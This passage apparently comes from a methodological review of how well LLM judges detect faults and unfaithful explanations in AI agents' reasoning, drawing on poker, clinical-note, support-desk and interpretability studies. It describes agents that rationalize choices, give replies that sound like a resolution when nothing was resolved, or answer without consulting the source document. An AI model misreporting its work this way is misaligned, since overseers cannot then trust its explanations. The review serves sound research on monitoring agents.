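Natural mistakes may be harder to locate than planted ones. In Mittal and Arike's test, the steps after the planted mistake came from the correct solution, so they could contradict the mistake and help expose it. Later steps in natural reasoning often build on the mistake instead, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may be where an earlier mistake becomes visible.

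Newer models have a similar problem on a different task. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, monitor household tasks for errors. The models raised a first alarm at the right point in 42% to 50% of the episodes with errors, and raised false alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct episodes. For humans, the figures were 73% and 17%.

A judge can be better at locating a fault than at identifying its type. Mohammadi's best judge, which read short records of about six steps, named the right step in all 209 cases where it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out. But it gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected.

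Some models can find the relevant sentence but can't tell whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one of the notes. The models saw one note at a time. Thirteen of them got both notes right in less than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin flips. On one English test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair as containing an error, it cited the faulty sentence in the note with the error about 70% of the time. Most of these models were small, and the one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, got both notes right in 42% of pairs on that set.

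A judge can identify a fault and still pass the explanation. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" on faulty records. In nine, the judge noted in its comment that the agent's reported value contradicted the hospital record. A test should therefore score the verdict, the fault's location and the fault's type separately.

### Missing steps

For their last task, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps. The judges scored how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. In a 13-step solution, the 70% deletion removes six steps.

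| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores stayed near 3, the score for including "most, but not all" of the relevant steps. The judges also ranked the solutions quite differently from the reference. At the largest deletion, the Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

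The reference scores are the weakest part of this experiment. They came from GPT-4.1, one of the judges, which was also given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps when it produced them. Mittal and Arike argue that the reference did not strongly favor GPT-4.1, because o4-mini's average scores were closer to it than GPT-4.1's own. But this does not show that the reference scores were right. A solution that keeps seven of its 13 steps still contains most of them, and a competent reader can often fill in a missing line of algebra. Even without the reference, the results show that scores fell little as more steps were deleted. DeepSeek-V3.1's average fell by only 0.6 points between the smallest deletion and the largest.

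Fox and colleagues found the same weakness, and their reference was more reliable because they knew which fact was missing from each note. They tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one flawed. When the flaw was added or altered text, the designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

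Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine. Detection improved with a prompt that had the judge list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. With this prompt, the judge caught 37% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 6%. The best of the eight original designs caught 8% at about the same false alarm rate, though the new prompt also allowed more room for reasoning.

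A judge with good overall accuracy can still miss omissions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven judges to choose the better of two answers. On a difficult set of 139 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76%, but it got only 37% right of the 30 pairs in which the worse answer left out an important qualification. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy but got 52% of those 30 pairs right. With so few pairs, these figures are imprecise.

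### Planted faults and natural ones

A judge may catch planted faults and miss the ones that agents actually make. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes. Automatic checks found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent stopped too early. A judge that had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops caught only 6 of these 13. In the planted version, the agent sent the customer a holding message. In the seven episodes the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the planted faults.

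Judges' scores also depend on which model writes the faults. Li and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o. When they had a Claude model write comparably subtle errors, the judges' scores were up to 40 points lower, but their rankings stayed similar for most kinds of error. A planted-fault test is therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting how many faults a judge will catch in ordinary use.

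Mittal and Arike acknowledge that judges may have spotted some of their rewritten steps from surface cues. They graded the original steps as a comparison but did not include harmless rewrites. Their false alarm rates therefore don't show whether the judges reacted to the broken logic or to the rewriting.

### Human labels on real reasoning

*FaithCoT-Bench* uses reasoning that models wrote on their own, without planted faults. Four models answered questions in logic, general knowledge, math and biology. Two experts labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. The benchmark has nearly 1,200 labelled chains, 389 of them unfaithful. The experts' kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.97, but this was their final agreement, so it does not show how often they agreed before discussion.

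The benchmark scores judges by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision. The better of two judging methods scored between 42% and 79%, depending on the subject and on which model wrote the chain. It averaged 74% on chains by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 47% on chains by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models may write more convincing unfaithful reasoning, as the paper suggests, but F1 also tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find. The score for random guessing dropped too, from 40% to 23%.

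The benchmark also shows why logical soundness is a poor substitute for faithfulness. The experts labelled 189 chains faithful even though they led to wrong answers, because the text seemed to show the model's real, mistaken reasoning. In 14 of 16 comparisons, a method that looked for errors step by step did worse than one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain. So a judge that does well on Mittal and Arike's test can check logic but may still be bad at judging faithfulness.

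However, the experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning either, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided arguments. In one case, a model wrote that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it did not originally stand for a phrase. The stated reason for the "unfaithful" label was that the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find any such reversal in the text. The published judging prompt also describes the same two types of unfaithfulness as the experts' instructions, so agreement with the experts partly measures whether a judge can apply the same guidelines.

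If researchers know what drives an agent's decisions, they can plant an unfaithful explanation. For the hotel agent, the sentence about a rating of 212 would be the faithful example and the sentence about the walk the unfaithful one. Neither benchmark includes such a test.

### How many explanations to test

Suppose someone wants to test their own judge and plants faults in 50 explanations. The judge catches 45, or 90%. Another 50 faults of the same kind could easily give a different result, so the report should include a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion p from n cases:

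(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the formula gives about 79% to 96%. If the judge caught 180 of 200 faults, the interval would be about 85% to 93%, roughly half as wide with four times as many cases.

The test should also include 50 undamaged explanations. Without them, a judge that flags too readily, like DeepSeek-V3.1, would look better than it is. Researchers also need to know both how often the judge catches planted faults and how often it flags undamaged explanations in order to correct a reported total for its errors.

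The false alarm rate has its own margin of error. If the judge flags 5 of the 50 undamaged explanations, the interval for the true rate is about 4% to 21%. If 5% of explanations in ordinary use are faulty and the judge catches 90% of them, about half of its flags would be right at a false alarm rate of 4%, but fewer than a fifth would be right at 21%. If the judge raises no false alarms in 50 undamaged explanations, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Mohammadi's best judge raised none in 100, so its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. When faults are rare, it makes sense to test more undamaged explanations than damaged ones.

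Estimating the catch rate for each kind of fault also takes more cases. If the 50 faults are split evenly among five kinds and the judge catches nine of the ten faults of one kind, the interval for its catch rate on that kind is about 60% to 98%.

These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Mohammadi planted 50 invented promises in the agent's replies but used only four different sentences. The best judge caught one of the sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 uses of the other three. Its overall detection rate of 18% therefore depended mostly on how often that one sentence appeared.

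## Checking the judge against facts recorded from the agent's environment

Researchers know the right answers in advance when they test a judge on planted faults. To test it on mistakes that agents make in ordinary use, they can use records of the agent's environment, such as the prices on a booking site, the test results for a code base or the cards in a card game. A program can save these facts at each decision, and researchers can then compare them with what the agent wrote and with the judge's verdict on it.

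The fullest attempt so far is TriEx, in which Wang and colleagues had six language models play poker and then grade the recorded decisions.

### Enough poker to follow the study

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. The first round of betting comes before any shared cards are dealt. Three shared cards then appear together (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. The pot, which is all the chips bet, goes to the best five-card hand, or to the last player left if everyone else folds.

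A hand's equity is its chance of winning. Pot odds give the price of a call as a share of the pot after the call:

pot odds = chips to call / (pot + chips to call)

If the pot holds 120 chips and a call costs 40, the pot odds are 40/160, or 0.25. Ignoring later betting, the call makes money on average if equity is above 0.25. A program can therefore work out from the record whether a call was worth making.

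TriEx estimated equity by repeatedly dealing the unseen cards at random and counting the wins. This ignores what the betting suggests about other players' cards. If a cautious player raises, that player probably has good cards, and the true chance of winning against that player is lower than the estimate. An agent that takes the raise into account may have good reason to rate its hand below the recorded figure.

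### Three views of one decision

The players were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok-3-mini, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, all released in 2025. They played 50 matches of 30 hands against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, from very cautious to reckless. The agents were not told who their opponents were.

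The first view is the explanation the agent wrote before acting. It consists of one or two sentences and some labelled fields, such as hand strength (weak, medium or strong), attitude to risk, goal and the opponent who most influenced the choice. The fields contain specific claims that others can check.

The second view is the agent's recorded beliefs about its opponents. After every hand, the agent rated each opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits, including aggressiveness, risk tolerance and how often the player bluffs (bets on a weak hand to make others fold). The software let each rating change by at most 0.05 per hand and put the current ratings in the agent's next prompt. These "beliefs" are therefore notes the agent can read, not measurements of the model's internal state.

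The third view is an outside audit. A judge received the cards, the equity estimate, the pot odds, the betting, and the agent's explanation, ratings and action. It scored the explanation from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including overall faithfulness, and decided whether the explanation was probably a rationalization, a justification made up to fit the choice. Separately, a fixed program, the rule-based checker, scored the same decisions by explicit criteria.

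Suppose an agent faces the 40-chip call above with an estimated equity of 18%. It calls, and explains that its hand is medium and the opponent bluffs a lot. The explanation sounds plausible on its own. The recorded cards show that the hand was weak and the call too expensive, but they don't show whether the agent expected a bluff. For that, we can check the ratings in the agent's own notes. If it had rated this opponent's bluffing at 0.2, that rating would conflict with its claim that the opponent bluffs a lot.

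The checker would flag this call because of the price. Suppose the agent instead folds and writes that the opponent never bluffs, despite having rated the opponent's bluffing at 0.9. A checker that scores only the action would pass this because the fold is sound, but comparing the explanation with the ratings would expose the conflict. A judge given the whole record could detect all of these problems, but it could also miss them or flag something harmless.

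All three views can also agree on an unfaithful explanation. An agent might rate the opponent's bluffing at 0.9, write "this player bluffs a lot" and call, even though it would have called at any rating. To find out whether the rating affected the call, someone has to change the rating and rerun the decision.

### What the judges and the checker found

The games produced 2,427 decisions for the audit. The judges labeled 43% of the explanations as rationalized, and the checker labeled 21% that way. Both rates rose as the hands progressed.

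| Stage | Decisions | Rationalized, according to the judges | Rationalized, according to the checker | Individual judges' correlation with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% | 0.12 to 0.27 |

Explanations may become less faithful as decisions become more complex, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the judges may also have made more mistakes on complicated hands, since their agreement with the checker fell at the flop too. The equity estimate is also less reliable there because it leaves out more of the betting. Without labels for the individual explanations, we cannot tell how much each of these three factors contributed.

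Riskier play accounts for only about two percentage points of the 30-point increase. The judges called 77% of explanations for high-risk actions rationalized, compared with 38% of the others, but the share of high-risk actions rose only from 9% to 14% between the first round and the flop.

Across all stages, the Spearman correlations between the six judges' faithfulness scores and the checker's scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.39. They were 0.37 to 0.46 for weak hands but only 0.06 to 0.22 for strong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that good play with a strong hand depends more on precise numbers, which are hard to check from a short text.

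They also take the judges' lower scores as a sign that judges catch failures that fixed rules miss, but the extra flags could just as well be false alarms.

### The checker measures how well the agent played

According to Wang and colleagues, the checker applies its criteria "to executed decisions only". It tests whether the action was legal, the price was right and the bet was a sensible size. These criteria measure the quality of the play rather than the faithfulness of the explanation.

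An agent can faithfully explain a bad play or invent a reason for a good one, and a perfect judge of faithfulness would disagree with the checker in both cases. A low correlation with the checker is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and a higher one might only mean that the judge gives lower scores to explanations of bad plays. Wang and colleagues accept that the checker does not provide ground truth for explanations, but they read the positive correlations as a sign that judges respond to more than plausible writing.

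For example, the checker marked all 278 high-risk actions as rationalized, even though the agents' explanations must have varied in quality. These actions make up slightly more than half of everything it flagged.

The judge's prompt has a similar weakness. If the agent's stated hand strength does not match the recorded one, the judge must give a score of 2 or less for that criterion. The prompt also recommends an overall faithfulness score of 2 or less after any major contradiction. An agent that sincerely overrates its hand would probably fail, even if its explanation is faithful. It is also unclear whether the agents saw the equity estimate. The paper describes it as part of their input, but the decision prompt in its appendix has no field for it.

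### Checking the steps of the explanation

A separate poker study comes closer to checking the explanation itself against a reference. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents write four labelled lines before acting: their estimated equity, the pot odds, the decision rule and the decision. A program could then compare the stated equity with a simulation, the decision with the rule, and the action with the decision.

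In one logged case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but the agent called instead and mentioned its hand's "marginal strength". A checker that only compared equity with the pot odds would pass this call, but the labelled lines show that the decision did not follow from the rule.

Haiku made 653 wrong decisions for which all four lines were readable. Its equity estimate was far off in 38% of them, it misapplied the rule in 33%, and the rest were close calls. All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. When Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions in which Haiku misapplied it fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

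These checks find inconsistencies but do not identify what caused the decision. The prompt dictated the rule, so the agent may never have relied on it. The remark about marginal strength may be the most faithful part of the explanation, even though it looks like the error.

The study also shows how easily the extraction step can create a false result. When a program searched Haiku's free text for phrases like "should raise", the stated decision seemed to contradict the action 26% of the time. This fell to 0.7% when the program read a labelled decision line instead. Free text often mentions several options before the final decision, and the program frequently picked the wrong one.

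Researchers can also put computed facts in the judge's prompt. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the equities and pot odds from poker software and told it to score only factual accuracy, from 0 to 2. This saves the judge from doing the arithmetic, but the published validation is weak. It used 20 professional-style explanations, prepared with GPT-5, and all of them received the maximum score, so a judge that always gives a 2 would have done equally well. Dai and colleagues had adjusted the prompt on good, medium and poor examples, but they report no test on new poor ones.

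### Why the pooled correlation is so high

TriEx also reports that the judges' combined scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the checker, about twice that of the best single judge. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pooling, arguing that judges use the scale differently but broadly agree on which explanations are better.

The appendix casts doubt on that. It has a table of the six judges' correlations with a stricter checker, which accounts for pot odds, the size of raises and the size of each player's stack relative to the pot. This table is identical to the one in the main paper to four decimal places, in both the preprint and the published version, although according to the text its correlations are lower. Either one table is a mistake or both report results for the same checker.

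The paper describes a checker twice, and the descriptions do not match. In the part on agents' explanations, which includes the pooled figure, the checker penalizes contradictions and missing claims, so it must read the explanation. In the part on individual judges, it scores only the action. The pooled figure may therefore come from a different checker than the figures for individual judges. The judge's prompt also has strict rules about contradictions and missing claims. If the checker behind the pooled figure applies similar rules, a high correlation between it and the judge is unsurprising.

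A rough calculation supports this reading. The six judges have an average correlation of 0.353 with the checker. If any two judges have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between their average score and the checker's is approximately

0.353 × √6 / √(1 + 5r).

The formula gives 0.78 only if r is about 0.05, which would mean the judges hardly agreed with each other. But Wang and colleagues describe the judges' agreement on overall faithfulness as uniformly high. With an r of 0.6, the formula gives only 0.43. The formula is for ordinary correlations and is approximate for rankings, but the gap between 0.43 and 0.78 is too large for that to matter much. Pooling may have helped, but it is very unlikely to explain most of the increase.

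### The judges were also the players

The six models that played also judged the explanations, so a model could grade its own. Wang and colleagues present using several models as a strength because it can reveal the quirks of one model or company. But they do not report how each model scored its own explanations compared with the others', so it is unclear whether the models favored their own.

The published charts of agreement between judges include a seventh model, GPT-5-mini, which did not play, but the tables of correlations with the checker leave it out. By contrast, *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, deliberately used a judge that was not one of the agents under test.

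### Judging beliefs, and the ordering of categories, rankings and scores

The judges also checked the agents' ratings of their opponents. For each opponent, a judge decided whether the agent had ranked that player too high, too low or about right on a trait, compared with the player's recorded behavior. The judge also scored from 0 to 1 how well the ratings matched the record overall. The table gives the accuracy of the judgments on individual opponents and the rank correlation between the overall score and the actual size of the mismatch, alongside the earlier results for explanations.

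| Judge | Direction of error right | Correlation for overall belief score | Correlation with checker on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.8% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Grok-3-mini | 99.2% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B had the highest correlations on explanations and the lowest on beliefs, so doing well on one question did not mean a judge would do well on the other. When the judges received a longer stretch of play, DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation on beliefs rose from 0.42 to above 0.6, but Qwen3-32B's stayed below 0.15.

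Wang and colleagues conclude from these results and the agreement between judges that categories, such as "too high" or "too low", vary least from one judge to another. Rankings vary more, and absolute scores vary most. They recommend relying on categories and rankings, and giving little weight to the exact value of a score.

The advice about exact scores is sensible, but the evidence for the ordering is weaker than it looks. The prompt for the belief audit contains the agent's ratings, the recorded statistics and instructions for ranking them. To find the direction of an error, the judge only has to put two short lists in order and compare them, which a few lines of code could do perfectly. The prompt gives no such procedure for the overall score and defines only the ends of the scale, "very aligned" and "very misaligned". The two tasks therefore differ in difficulty as well as in the form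 of the answer.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without a base rate, because the paper does not report how often the right answer was "too high", "too low" or "about right". By the end of a match, the agents' rankings of the five fixed-style players on aggressiveness correlated at 0.73 to 0.83 with the true order. With five players, a correlation of 0.8 means, for example, that two pairs of neighbors have swapped places. In that case, if one place off counts as "about right", a judge that always answers "about right" would score 100% on all five players.

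A high agreement rate can overstate a judge's reliability. In *AgentLTL*, a judge and a program both checked whether the records of 1,917 runs supported the agent's answer. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The program found support in 20.9% of cases, so a judge that always answered "unsupported" would have agreed with it 79.1% of the time.

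Wang and colleagues measure the instability of the belief scores with rank correlations. Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.12, which means its scores put two cases in the wrong order nearly as often as in the right one. This complicates the case against scores, because the model's rankings were unreliable too.

The results on explanations are hard to reconcile with a general rule that categories are safest. Ranking the six agents by the share of their explanations marked as rationalized, which is a category, gives a correlation of only 0.31 between the judges' ranking and the checker's. Ranking them by average faithfulness score gives 0.94. Six agents are too few for a firm conclusion, and these correlations compare judges with a checker rather than with each other. A proper test would ask the same judges the same question in all three forms.

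### Do the recorded beliefs affect the play?

A record of an agent's beliefs helps to check its explanation only if the beliefs have some influence on its actions. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed one rating, left the rest of the prompt alone and reran the decision. They used the formula

p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ), with δ = 2.5 to raise a rating and −2.5 to lower it.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), and σ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. An edit of 2.5 multiplies or divides the odds by about 12, so a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. In normal play, a change this large would take at least nine hands.

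Across the models, the action after an edit differed from the original in about 26% of cases. But language models can also choose differently when nothing has changed, so for the aggressiveness rating, the study includes reruns without an edit as a control. The figures below average the results for raised and lowered ratings.

| Agent | Action changed on a plain rerun | Action changed after a belief edit |
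|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Grok-3-mini | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Only Llama-4-Maverick shows a difference of more than about one point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are similar and base their argument on the direction of the shifts instead. They report that 88% to 89% of the shifts were consistent with the meaning of the edit, whereas random shifts should go in either direction equally often.

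That argument would be stronger if they had specified which shifts they expected. Against a more aggressive opponent, an agent might sensibly fold more often to avoid risk or call more often to catch bluffs. The changes in the agents' actions also did not clearly depend on the direction of the edit. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 points less often after the edit that raised the rating, and 4.8 points less often after the one that lowered it. Qwen3-32B raised about 4 points more often in both cases. If opposite edits have the same effect, the cause is probably something about rerunning the decision.

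The ratings may still have influenced the decisions, because an edit could change which decisions flip without changing how many do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), writing a model's beliefs about its opponent into the prompt strongly affected its choices but did not reliably improve the results. To settle the question for TriEx, researchers would have to compare the edited reruns with plain reruns, using two batches of plain reruns to measure normal variation.

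Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about a similar result in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Their agents played Werewolf, in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. A separate program estimated each player's role from the events of the game. When the agents had these estimates in their prompts, the non-werewolf side won 39% of 200 games, compared with 20.5% of matching games without the estimates.

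The agents' actions matched what the estimates recommended only about 21% of the time. Also, giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped their opponents more than giving them only to the opponents did. Gao and colleagues therefore report an association and leave the cause open. An auditor who had only the win rates and the belief records could easily have concluded that the agents won more because they used the beliefs.

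### What to record in other settings

Most agents do not play games with known rules, but many work with systems that can keep similar records. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applied the idea to agents that answer questions from company documents, tickets and messages. In one case, two language-model judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher. The log showed that the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on, and a program that scored the log gave the answer 0.

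The program can check whether the agent looked in the right places before claiming that something did not exist. It can also check whether the agent used only information that the person it was asked about could have had at the time. Suppose someone asks whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An answer based on a report from March 12 may be factually right but still invalid. The program can detect this only if the log records dates and access rights as well as the text of the documents.

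The same approach would work for the hotel agent that gave a five-minute walk as its reason for booking the Harbour.

| What to record | For the hotel agent | What a tester can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the agent's prompt | The request and the three listings, as they were at that moment | Whether the cited facts were available and correct |
| Every search and its result | The sites visited and the hotels returned | Whether it really compared what it claimed to compare |
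| Notes and estimates it kept | "Colleague prefers short walks: 0.8" | Whether its stated reason fits its own notes |
| The explanation, with labelled claims, and the time of writing | Main reason: distance | Whether the claim came before the action, without guessing at free text |
| The action it chose and the action the software carried out | Harbour chosen, Harbour booked | Whether a mismatch came from the agent or the software |
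| Facts hidden from the agent | The true walking time | Whether an error came from bad information |
| Model version, settings and a copy of the environment | The saved listings, ready to edit | Whether changing the distance changes the booking |

The action the agent chose and the action the software executed need separate entries. In TriEx's poker games, for example, if an agent tried to check (pass without betting) when it faced a bet, the software turned the check into a fold. If it tried to raise when that was not allowed, the software made it call. A judge that saw only the executed action could accuse the agent of contradicting itself when the software had made the change.

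Facts hidden from the agents need separate storage too. In Gao and colleagues' system, the game engine kept the true roles, and each agent received only the information its role allowed. The researchers used the true roles after the game. Without this separation, an auditor could not tell whether an agent had worked something out or had seen the answer.

Some newer judges collect evidence themselves. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that carries out explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the state of the environment, and uses the results in its verdict. These checks can fill gaps in a log, but only if the facts are still available. A judge that looks up the Harbour a week later may find a new price and 60 more reviews, so the saved listing is better evidence of what the agent saw.

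Flynt restricts the method to failures that appear in the record, such as missing searches or forbidden sources. Even a complete log can show that an agent opened the right document without proving that the agent relied on it. Similarly, the hotel listings support the five-minute walk but don't show why the agent chose the hotel. The saved listings are most useful for investigating that cause, because engineers can change the distance and the number of reviews one at a time. Engineers should run each version several times, including the unedited one, because the TriEx agents changed 15% to 29% of their actions even when the prompt stayed the same.

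## Comparing the judge with human graders

Researchers can use an agent's log to check a claim that a hotel is five minutes away, but not to check whether an explanation is clear or whether a reader could act on it. For properties like these, they usually compare the judge's grades with human grades. People make mistakes and disagree with each other, so researchers have to check the human grades before using them to test a judge.

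### How to run the comparison

1. **Draw a sample of explanations.** The fairest choice is a random sample of the explanations that the judge will grade in practice. It should cover many different cases, because ten explanations of one hotel booking are weak evidence about other bookings.

2. **Write the instructions and try them out.** For Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, four legal experts labeled three court decisions separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. They repeated this with new decisions until they had used twelve.

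3. **Have at least two people grade each explanation, separately and blind.** "Blind" means that they do not know which system wrote the text or how the judge scored it. The grading software of Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, hid the names of the models and shuffled their order.

4. **Measure how well the graders agree before they discuss their grades**, usually with kappa.

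5. **Combine the human grades by a rule chosen in advance.** The rule might take the average, the majority verdict or the lower of two scores.

6. **Compare the judge with the combined grades, one question at a time.** The judge should have the same instructions and material as the people. If only the people saw the agent's log, low agreement might reflect the judge's missing information rather than poor judgment.

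### How human agreement limits the result

Suppose that any two graders' scores have a correlation of r, and that their errors are independent and equally large. Imagine a perfect judge, whose scores equal the average that a huge number of such graders would give. Its correlation with the average of k graders would be about

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

If the scores of two human graders correlate at 0.5, the highest correlation we can expect between a judge and the graders is 0.71 for one grader, 0.82 for the average of two and 0.91 for the average of five. A judge that correlates at 0.7 with a single grader could then be almost perfect. But if the graders correlate at 0.9, the maximum for one grader is 0.95, and a judge at 0.7 has a lot of room for improvement. We can't tell which is the case without knowing how well the human graders agree.

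A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each give the wrong verdict on 10% of explanations, independently, they agree on 82% of them. A perfect judge would agree with each person on 90%. A judge that made mistakes as often as they do, also independently, would agree with each person on 82%. Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore a good sign only if people are usually right.

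High agreement between two human graders does not prove that their grades are correct. If both graders prefer fluent writing, they will make the same mistakes, and a judge with the same preference will agree with them.

### Two graders with an answer key

Khan and colleagues followed most of the procedure when they tested whether agents can explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a neural network that together perform a task. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from small networks trained to follow known programs, so the researchers know what each component does. For example, one network reads a string of letters and computes the fraction so far that are "x". One of its components detects each "x", and another computes the fraction. An agent has to discover these roles by experimenting on the components.

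Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the agents' work, and the lower of their two scores counted. Two graduate students in computer science graded a sample of it under the same rule.

| What they graded | Number graded | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a component's role | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Description of the whole task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
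| Plan for testing a hypothesis about a component | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On the testing plans, the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Khan and colleagues still left this measure out of the benchmark's official scores, because the low agreement among the people suggested that the question was too subjective. On a smaller sample that covered more agents, the kappa for this question ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, depending on which judge was compared with which person.

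For the other two questions, people and judges both saw a correct description and decided whether the agent's version matched it. The kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 are therefore good evidence that the judges can compare two descriptions, but not that they can recognize a wrong one without seeing the correct one. The testing plans had no correct version to compare against, which may partly explain why people disagreed about them.

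### One expert and thirty documents

Namazov and colleagues got much worse results. They trained a model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automatic methods then extracted the fragments of text that supposedly drove the prediction, and a legal expert separately extracted the passages that supported finding a violation. This produced 30 sets of extracts, three for each of ten cases. A second expert decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to justify one.

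Three judges answered the same two questions. The highest kappa was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B on whether the extracts were enough. The lowest was −0.23, which is worse than chance. With only 30 documents, the 95% interval for the best result was 0.05 to 0.71, which spans almost no agreement to quite good agreement. The results also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added examples of the expert's grades, Llama's kappa on that question fell to 0.30, while Gemma 2 27B's rose from −0.03 to 0.20.

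These two studies don't show that judges understand neural networks better than law. The judges in the legal study were open models from 2023 and 2024, much older than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they had no answer key. The legal study also had only one human grader, so we don't know how often another lawyer would have disagreed. The repeated revisions of the instructions suggest that the questions were hard for lawyers too.

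### Explanations of agents that play games

Some of the work closest to grading AI agents is on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. These programs do not write explanations, so researchers have a language model write them.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) examines a language model's explanations of an AI agent playing Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft with three engines. The model receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, the action taken, and an estimate of how much each measurement influenced that action. A panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 graded the explanations by majority vote, scoring each from 0 to 2 for soundness (correct reasoning about the game) and from 0 to 2 for fidelity (naming the most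 influential measurements).

The abstract reports a weighted kappa of 0.77 between the panel and human experts, but the detailed results give lower figures, 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, which are safer to cite. The panel gave the same soundness score as the experts 76% of the time. A judge that always answered 2 would have matched the experts 75% of the time, because they gave 148 of the 198 explanations a 2.

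The panel did worst on borderline explanations, those the experts had scored 1. It matched the experts on only one of the 12 such scores for soundness and three of the 20 for fidelity. Belouadah and colleagues found two main causes. Judges sometimes took wording too literally, treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". They also gave full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly right. For example, an explanation might state precisely how an action slows the craft, but add only that it "stabilizes rotation". The experts marked down such vagueness, but the panel often did not.

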